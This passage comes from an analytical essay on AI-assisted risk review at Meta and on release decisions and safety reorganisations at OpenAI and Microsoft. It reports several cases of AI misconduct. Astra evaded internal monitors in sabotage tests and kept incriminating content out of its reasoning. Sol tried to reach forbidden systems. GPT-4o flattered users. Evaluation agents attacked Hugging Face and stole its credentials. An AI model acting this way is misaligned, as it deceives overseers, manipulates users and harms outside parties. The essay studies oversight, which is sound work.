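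Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and auditing the results. The documents showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both can be true, since even a sensitive field has trivial updates, such as a new button colour in a teenager's settings. But the plan left much of the judgement about which updates are trivial to the product team.

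The FTC's order does not seem to forbid automation. It requires a privacy review without specifying that a person must do it, and requires the company to adjust its programme when more efficient technology becomes available. The first assessor, the consultancy Protiviti, also supported giving product teams some of the work. Swift (2021) reports in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* that Protiviti found product teams run the day-to-day controls in nearly all effective privacy programmes. But Protiviti also wanted Facebook to strengthen its independent privacy standards and oversight. Facebook (2021) replied with a promise to make its privacy organisation an independent compliance function. That promise is harder to reconcile with privacy staff later losing authority over launches.

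### Fewer reviewers, then a wider review

In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. Most of the people affected reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). "Integrity" is Meta's term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. Protti wrote in a memo that, with better automation and technical controls, "we don't need as many roles", as quoted in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. The cuts also affected product risk programme managers, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. Their job title resembles that of the managers who ran the old privacy reviews.

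Meta had more than 3,000 people working mainly on privacy at the start of that year, so the cuts were small compared with that total. But they may have been large compared with the number of reviewers, since many of the 3,000 probably built privacy tools or set policy.

Protti's announcement in March 2026 gives experts a bigger role than the 2025 plan did. AI scans proposals and code while engineers are still writing them, and suggests fixes. In most cases, AI does a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the hardest problems. Yet Protti also wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", and does not say whether experts check every result or only a sample. At 20,000 reviews a year, the lowest figure that fits "tens of thousands", experts would make 20,000 checks if they checked every result, or 1,000 if they checked one in twenty.

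### What AI can check, and what it may miss

The case for automation is strongest for questions with a definite answer in the code. In the talk *Privacy Review for Non-Maniacs*, Meta engineer Cohn-Gordon (2026) compares privacy review to software testing. A computer can automatically check whether every code change passes its tests, so nobody would ask programmers to prove it with a questionnaire and screenshots. Cohn-Gordon argues that companies should also automate checks of privacy requirements, such as the requirement that a new feature work with the tools that delete users' data.

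A failure in Messenger Kids, Meta's chat app for children under 13, supports this. The app was supposed to let children talk only to contacts their parents had approved. But from June 2018 to July 2019, its Android version did not always check whether children in a new group chat were approved to talk to one another, according to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*. An automated test that created a group of children who weren't approved to talk to one another could have found this flaw, but a questionnaire might easily have missed it, since the product team would have answered that the app required parents' approval.

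Protti's claims of earlier detection and greater consistency are therefore plausible for this kind of problem. But consistency can also do harm, because a mistaken rule in a shared system affects every product the system reviews, which is the kind of common-mode error Sagan described. Two human reviewers might disagree and expose the mistake.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, thinks AI is unsuited to this work. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) makes the group's case that AI can only repeat patterns and so cannot identify new risks. That claim is too strong, because AI systems now find previously unknown software flaws. The paper's narrower argument is that a system trained on Meta's past decisions would learn to approve what Meta used to approve. How far this applies depends on how Meta built the system. Protti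 describes it as comparing products with a library of policies and regulations. That would make it less dependent on old approvals but could make it worse at identifying dangers that no rule covers yet.

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also stress social context. Facebook once let advertisers choose which racial groups saw their housing adverts. The software worked as intended, but landlords might use it to discriminate. A human or AI reviewer would have had to think about housing discrimination as well as data flows to spot the danger.

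Human review at Meta did not guarantee safety either. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji describe an internal document that permitted chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist. Employees who objected to letting minors use such chatbots reportedly had little influence on Zuckerberg. More human reviewers would not have helped much if the chief executive could ignore them.

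Former employees worried about incentives as much as about AI. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and are not evaluated mainly on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch products. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. The same problem would arise with a paper form, because it comes from the kind of incentives Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled.

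Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more favourable and thought automated flags could reduce duplicated work if people checked them. All these former employees spoke while the system was being introduced, so they were predicting its effects.

Whether automation frees experts for hard cases depends on how many of those cases reach them. Suppose, using invented figures, that busy reviewers used to catch 70% of all serious problems, and that experts with more time now catch 90% of the ones they see. If the AI system catches none of the problems that experts don't see, at least 78% of serious problems must reach an expert for the new process to match the old one, because 0.9 × 0.78 is about 0.7. If the system catches half of them, only 50% must reach an expert. It therefore matters who decides that a case needs an expert.

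### Merging and automation came together

IAPP's *Meta's risk evolution* (2025), which introduces an interview with Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, describes a single update that extended the review process to more kinds of risk and automated it. Comparing launches before and after the update would therefore measure the combined effect of the two changes.

Suppose the share of serious problems that reviewers miss rose from 10% to 16%. Merging the reviews might have caused the whole increase, perhaps because privacy experts had become generalists. Or merging might have lowered the share by two percentage points while automation raised it by eight. In the second case, an AI lab that blamed the merger would reject the part of the reform that had helped.

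Merging reviews and automating them will probably have different effects. Merging should help most with risks that interact. For example, a feature that checks users' ages by asking for identity documents protects children but creates a store of sensitive data. But privacy may get less attention when it is one risk among many. Automation lets a company check far more code, but an unfamiliar danger may get through if nobody questions the result.

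The job cuts and the loss of authority over launches could each also have raised the number of misses. A privacy expert might spot problems as reliably as before but be unable to delay the product.

Privacy also has more protection inside Risk Review than other risks do. The FTC's order still requires a separate record of each privacy decision, even when the same form covers other subjects, but it requires no such record for violent content or falsehoods. If merging the reviews caused reviewers to neglect one of those areas, the damage could be greater than in privacy and harder for an outsider to find.

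A better comparison would need a company that merged its reviews but kept people doing them, or one that automated a separate privacy review. Meta's operations in Europe might come close to the first case. According to the documents NPR saw, decisions about products and user data in the EU would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland. If staff there still reviewed products themselves under the merged process, Meta could compare the same feature inside and outside the EU. It is unclear whether they use the same AI tools as reviewers elsewhere, and stricter European law would also affect the results.

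### The missing figures

Three figures would do most to settle the argument:

- **Missed problems:** how many serious problems each kind of review failed to catch, including those that users or regulators found later.
- **Escalations:** how many cases went to a human expert, and whether the AI system or the product team sent them.
- **Reversals:** how many products Meta withdrew or changed after launch because of a risk that the review should have caught.

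The escalation rate and the number of reversals could each mislead if used alone. A low escalation rate might mean that the AI system handles most cases well, or that product teams avoid the experts. Reversals might rise because reviews got worse, or because Meta's continuous monitoring got better at finding old mistakes.

Meta could use the audits it already does to estimate directly how often its AI system passes products with serious problems. Suppose it automates 18,000 of 20,000 reviews a year, and specialists recheck a random 500 of the products that the system passed, without seeing its findings. If they found serious problems in 10, the estimated rate would be 2%, or about 360 products a year if nearly all 18,000 passed. If they found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 108 a year. Giving some of the sample to privacy specialists and some to general risk reviewers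 would also show whether specialists catch more.

As of December 2026, Meta, its assessor and the FTC do not appear to have published any of the three figures, and Protti's announcement gives none. Protiviti's first report found that the foundations of the privacy programme were in place but that "substantial additional work" remained. The FTC released the report with heavy redactions, some of which seem to cover details about automation. A fuller version still had large gaps, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*.

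In May 2023, the FTC used the assessor's findings to propose banning all new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied with the order. This would have given an outsider something close to a veto. Meta called the proposal a "political stunt" and objected that the assessment covered only the first six months of a 20-year order. The findings on Privacy Review are blacked out in the public version of the FTC's case. In a heading in its 847-page response, Meta (2024) claims that it had addressed all the assessor's 2021 findings, but the text below that heading is also blacked out.

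Some of the data should exist. The quarterly lists of privacy decisions go to the assessor, and the FTC can ask for them, so either could check whether rejections and conditional approvals fell after spring 2025. Meta must also report cases in which outside developers misused the data of 500 or more users. Someone with both sets of records could trace some of those incidents back to the review that failed to prevent them.

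The assessor has not yet had to report on a full period under the new system. Under the order's two-year schedule, the current assessment period runs from April 2025 to April 2027, and the report is due about two months later. Even a favourable report would warrant some caution. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* recounts that Google's assessor gave the company's privacy programme a favourable assessment in 2012, and that the FTC acted only after The Wall Street Journal revealed that Google had bypassed privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser.

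Two court cases in autumn 2026 are further reasons to want independent figures, though neither is about Risk Review. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for what the judge called "systematically broadcast" lies about its privacy practices (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). In November, Meta's lawyer argued that a federal court in Washington, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the 2020 settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

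Meta conducts enough reviews to be one of the few companies that could measure these effects well. An AI lab that released 12 models a year, 5% of them with a serious flaw, would submit a flawed model to its deployment gate about once every 20 months. It could change its review process several times before it had enough cases to tell whether any change had worked.

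## Release decisions and reorganisations at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI makes far fewer release decisions than Meta, but outsiders know more about how it made some of them. The company has announced a few pauses. Other decisions became public through former employees and Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival lab. Several directors and safety staff testified under oath at the trial in spring 2026.

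Four cases are public in enough detail to compare:

| Case | Who had a concern | What happened | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed models, before May 2026 | The board's safety committee | The committee asked for delays and met no resistance | Sworn testimony by its chair |
| Astra, August to September 2026 | Cyber evaluators | OpenAI paused parts of the work, then released the model 27 days after its first public warning | OpenAI's announcements |
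| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers | OpenAI launched it and began withdrawing it three days later | OpenAI's own review |
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Staff at OpenAI | Microsoft reportedly went ahead without the joint safety board's approval | Former employees, and conflicting statements from Microsoft |

### Two formal delays

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified on May 12, 2026 that the committee had formally ordered two delays and that its questions had caused others. He also said that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the trial transcript.

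Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the delays happened, because he was under oath and the group quoting him is a critic of OpenAI with little reason to flatter the committee. But the public doesn't know which models he meant, what was wrong with them or how long their releases were delayed. A biologist's warning might have prompted one of the requests, or the directors might have come up with both themselves.

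The committee's questions may matter more than its formal requests. Asking for another test delays a model's release without anyone having to prove that the model is dangerous. Columbia's engineers lacked that power when they wanted photographs of the wing. Management can also accept a question more easily than a refusal, because nobody has to admit a mistake.

The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee makes requests only when it expects agreement. Kolter is the only director of OpenAI's nonprofit who does not also sit on the board of the business. The committee has four members, and Fortune (2025) describes its remit as ranging from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. All four are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff.

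It would help to know how many releases the committee reviewed. Two formal delays would suggest an active committee if it reviewed 10 releases, but one that rarely steps in if it reviewed 100.

### The Astra decision

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in its Astra model, which was still in development. It said it would slow the work until it had the right safeguards, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

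OpenAI paused only some of its work. After the Hugging Face incident in July, it stopped certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work due to move first. The large run restarted on August 28. OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating on September 1 and released Astra on September 3.

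Automated tests gave the first evidence that Astra could exploit software flaws, and human experts helped to confirm it. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but some of the answers may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component, and Astra found and exploited two more that nobody had known about. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and, starting from an ordinary user's account, took full control of a hardened operating system.

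The warning was effective partly because OpenAI had set the threshold in advance. Its framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches "Critical", so the evaluators only had to show that Astra might be such a model, without having to persuade anyone that such a model would be dangerous. But the Hugging Face incident had come to light less than three weeks earlier, and OpenAI cited both the warning and the incident as reasons for slowing down. Without the incident, the same test results might have led to a shorter pause or none.

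The framework was less useful for deciding when to resume. OpenAI had said it would update the document before any model became "Critical", but Astra reached that level before the update. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising safeguards it should already have specified. Any specialist who thought those safeguards too weak would have had no published standard to cite.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first and added monitoring that can stop a task. It warned users that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In effect, the company accepted many small interruptions to legitimate requests so that it could release the whole model.

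OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Monitoring was one of the safeguards that justified the release, so an alignment reviewer could reasonably have wanted to hold the release longer.

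OpenAI responded that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide. Without that instruction, Astra behaved better than Sol. In simulated cyber tests that offered a tempting way to cheat, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden systems 56% of the time, while Astra never tried. That is reassuring, but Astra would also have scored zero if it had recognised the trap.

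OpenAI does not appear to have published what its Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether any specialist disagreed or whether Kolter's committee asked for more time. The best-documented pause in the industry therefore shows that a specialist finding can delay a model, but it does not show whether the final release went against anyone's advice.

Other labs were also slowing some releases or rolling them out in stages, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, though METR expressed less confidence in them in its October review.

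### Testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

Safety testers had about a week to test GPT-4o before OpenAI launched it in May 2024. A company representative defended the process in a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal. Leaders had agreed in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed the tests for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities.

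A fallback like this makes it much easier to say no, because the company can keep its launch date. It doesn't help with a danger that takes longer than a week to find. The account comes from a representative defending the company, and OpenAI never had to use the fallback, so nobody knows how alarming a result would have triggered it.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. In a review published a week later, OpenAI explained that its automated tests had looked good and that a trial comparing the old and new versions suggested users liked the change. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their impression. OpenAI launched the update based on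 the test and trial results, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

The user trial was a particularly poor check on this flaw because people often enjoy flattery. More data of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The testers were in a worse position than Astra's cyber evaluators, who could point to a written threshold and show working attacks.

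OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the old version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this quickly because ChatGPT runs on the company's own servers and the old version still existed. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, and nobody can withdraw instructions for making a pathogen once someone has copied them.

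OpenAI also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, build tests for sycophancy and let some volunteers try updates early. These changes make it harder for an approver to dismiss a vague warning, but the approver still makes the decision.

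OpenAI's review is fairly credible because the company admits something embarrassing in it. But OpenAI doesn't say how many testers had doubts or how strongly they objected. Launching was a more understandable mistake if two out of fifty testers felt uneasy than if half did.

### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI once shared a deployment gate called the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release or later deployment, and that they had used the board for several models, including GPT-4.

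Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that Microsoft had avoided this gate. In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider launch. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this in the same New York Times story, carried by the NZ Herald, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor to the safety board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023.

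Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but later evidence supports much of it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, discussed the test under oath in 2026. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk but wanted "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site summarising a magazine investigation, reports that Microsoft has since confirmed testing GPT-4 in Bing in India, and that OpenAI had advised against it.

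Microsoft's earlier statements are hard to reconcile with that confirmation. In 2023, it told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020. That could be true of the first tests but leave out a later switch to GPT-4. The test without approval probably happened, but the public record doesn't show how many people used the model or what the board would have decided.

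The chatbot had behaved oddly with users in India months before a widely reported conversation in February 2023, in which it told a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him (Fortune, 2023). IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* gives a third-hand account that OpenAI had warned against that wider launch too.

OpenAI's directors also had trouble learning what the safety board had decided. Madhyamam Online reports that Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about the Indian test informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the directors the same winter that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later found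 that it had approved only one.

Harrison Dupré (2026) reports a third case in *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had wrongly claimed that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, according to the Piedmont Exedra. Both accounts may describe the same episode, and a lawyer's allegation is not evidence that it happened. Altman's allies have long dismissed accusations that he misled colleagues.

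If these accounts are right, someone went ahead without asking or gave others the wrong answer, so nobody had to overrule a reviewer as NASA's managers overruled engineers. A veto can't prevent this unless the people who switch the model on check for the reviewer's approval themselves. A developer could build this check into its release software and have reviewers report directly to the board.

Merging the decision makes such a check more important. If a product team needs only one approval, a false claim that it has been given can be enough to deploy the product. If four reviewers each held a veto, the team would still need three more approvals.

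### What happened to the Preparedness team

In May 2026, Kolter told the court that OpenAI's roughly 200 safety staff worked in separate teams on safeguards and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, rules for model behaviour, and investigations, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. The preparedness team dealt with the framework for catastrophic risks. OpenAI had broken up two other safety teams in 2024, one on controlling very advanced AI and the other on society's readiness for it. Kolter said that other teams had taken on some of their research. Campbell, who had been on the readiness team, left the company because no other job there seemed to offer the same work.

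The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic model risks at the end of July and gave the work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and cyber. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this, saying that the team still exists and that the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, gives both versions and points out that both describe the work as divided by subject. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, later admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

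The dispute is therefore mostly about whether people who report to different leaders are still a team. A change like this can increase specialisation. A cyber lead who works beside the engineers building cyber safeguards can learn about a weakness early and get it fixed without going through a central office, and the biology lead can concentrate on biology. On this reading, OpenAI separated its analysis rather than merging it.

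The same change can also remove the people who compared one field with another. A central team might notice when an alignment finding undermined a biosecurity result, and it could insist on the same standard of evidence in every field. Three subject leads form three pairs who need to keep each other informed. Adding alignment and privacy leads would make ten pairs, and nobody may feel responsible for connecting some of them.

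OpenAI may have separated the analysis while concentrating control over it. Jain now connects the three fields, but a head of safety has many other duties and may see mostly summaries. If all disagreements pass through one manager, that manager can also settle them before the Safety Advisory Group hears about them.

The Astra warning came about a week after the reported change, so the new arrangement did not stop cyber evaluators from raising an alarm. But much of the testing may have started under the old arrangement, and subject leads should be good at handling a danger within a single field. A better test would be a problem that looked minor to each lead but serious to someone who saw all their results. It would also help to know who now writes the combined report on a model's capabilities, and whether a subject lead can take a concern to someone above Jain.

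### Harm before the gate

In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents caused serious harm before anyone had asked to release the models behind them. OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation, one of the tests that inform a release decision. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, stealing internal credentials and copying private code.

Not For Private Gain describes the missed chances to stop the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been using an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's incident responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. The attack followed. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face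 had disclosed the breach and reported it to the police.

The group thinks the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. That is easier to see in hindsight, but the responders did have to decide in June whether to stop, far from any deployment gate. Four specialists with vetoes over the public release could all have been waiting for results from the test that was causing the harm.

OpenAI's retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. But the company had concentrated its internal monitoring on staff use and its most advanced training runs, which it considered riskier.

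In June, the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI has since reversed that burden of proof. When its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also says that a model must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it.

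A false alarm does less harm during a test than at a public launch, because pausing a test for an afternoon delays some research, while holding back a finished model may disappoint customers and investors. A company that won't give specialists a veto over releases may therefore still let them stop an experiment.

It is unclear whether the board's committee knew about the earlier containment failures. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation, but a committee that reviews models shortly before release would have had no reason to look at this test in June.

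### What a handful of cases can prove

These cases show that OpenAI's committee can delay a model, that a written threshold can slow one down, and that a company can launch a product despite its testers' doubts. Because the cases did not become public at random, they can't establish how often such things happen.

Companies tend to announce pauses that make them look careful, while lawsuits and former employees tend to reveal decisions that make them look careless. Suppose a lab receives 100 objections, upholds 80 and overrides 20. If a tenth of the upheld objections and half of the overridden ones become public, outsiders will see 8 upheld and 10 overridden. They will conclude that the lab overrides most objections, although it upheld four out of five. If upheld objections were more likely to become public than overridden ones, a reckless lab could look cautious.

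A list of overrides would also leave out warnings that specialists softened in advance and risky features that product teams quietly dropped.

The cases also can't show whether separate vetoes would have worked better. OpenAI's chief executive or leadership made the final decision in most of them, and no similar lab has four specialist vetoes for comparison. Giving the GPT-4o testers a veto might have prevented that launch, but it might also have blocked many good updates that felt strange at first.

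OpenAI could improve the evidence with little extra work, because its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware already require an annual public report on its mission. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to explain in the first report when and how the committee delayed models. If OpenAI also gave the number of releases the committee reviewed, outsiders could start to judge how often the committee steps in.
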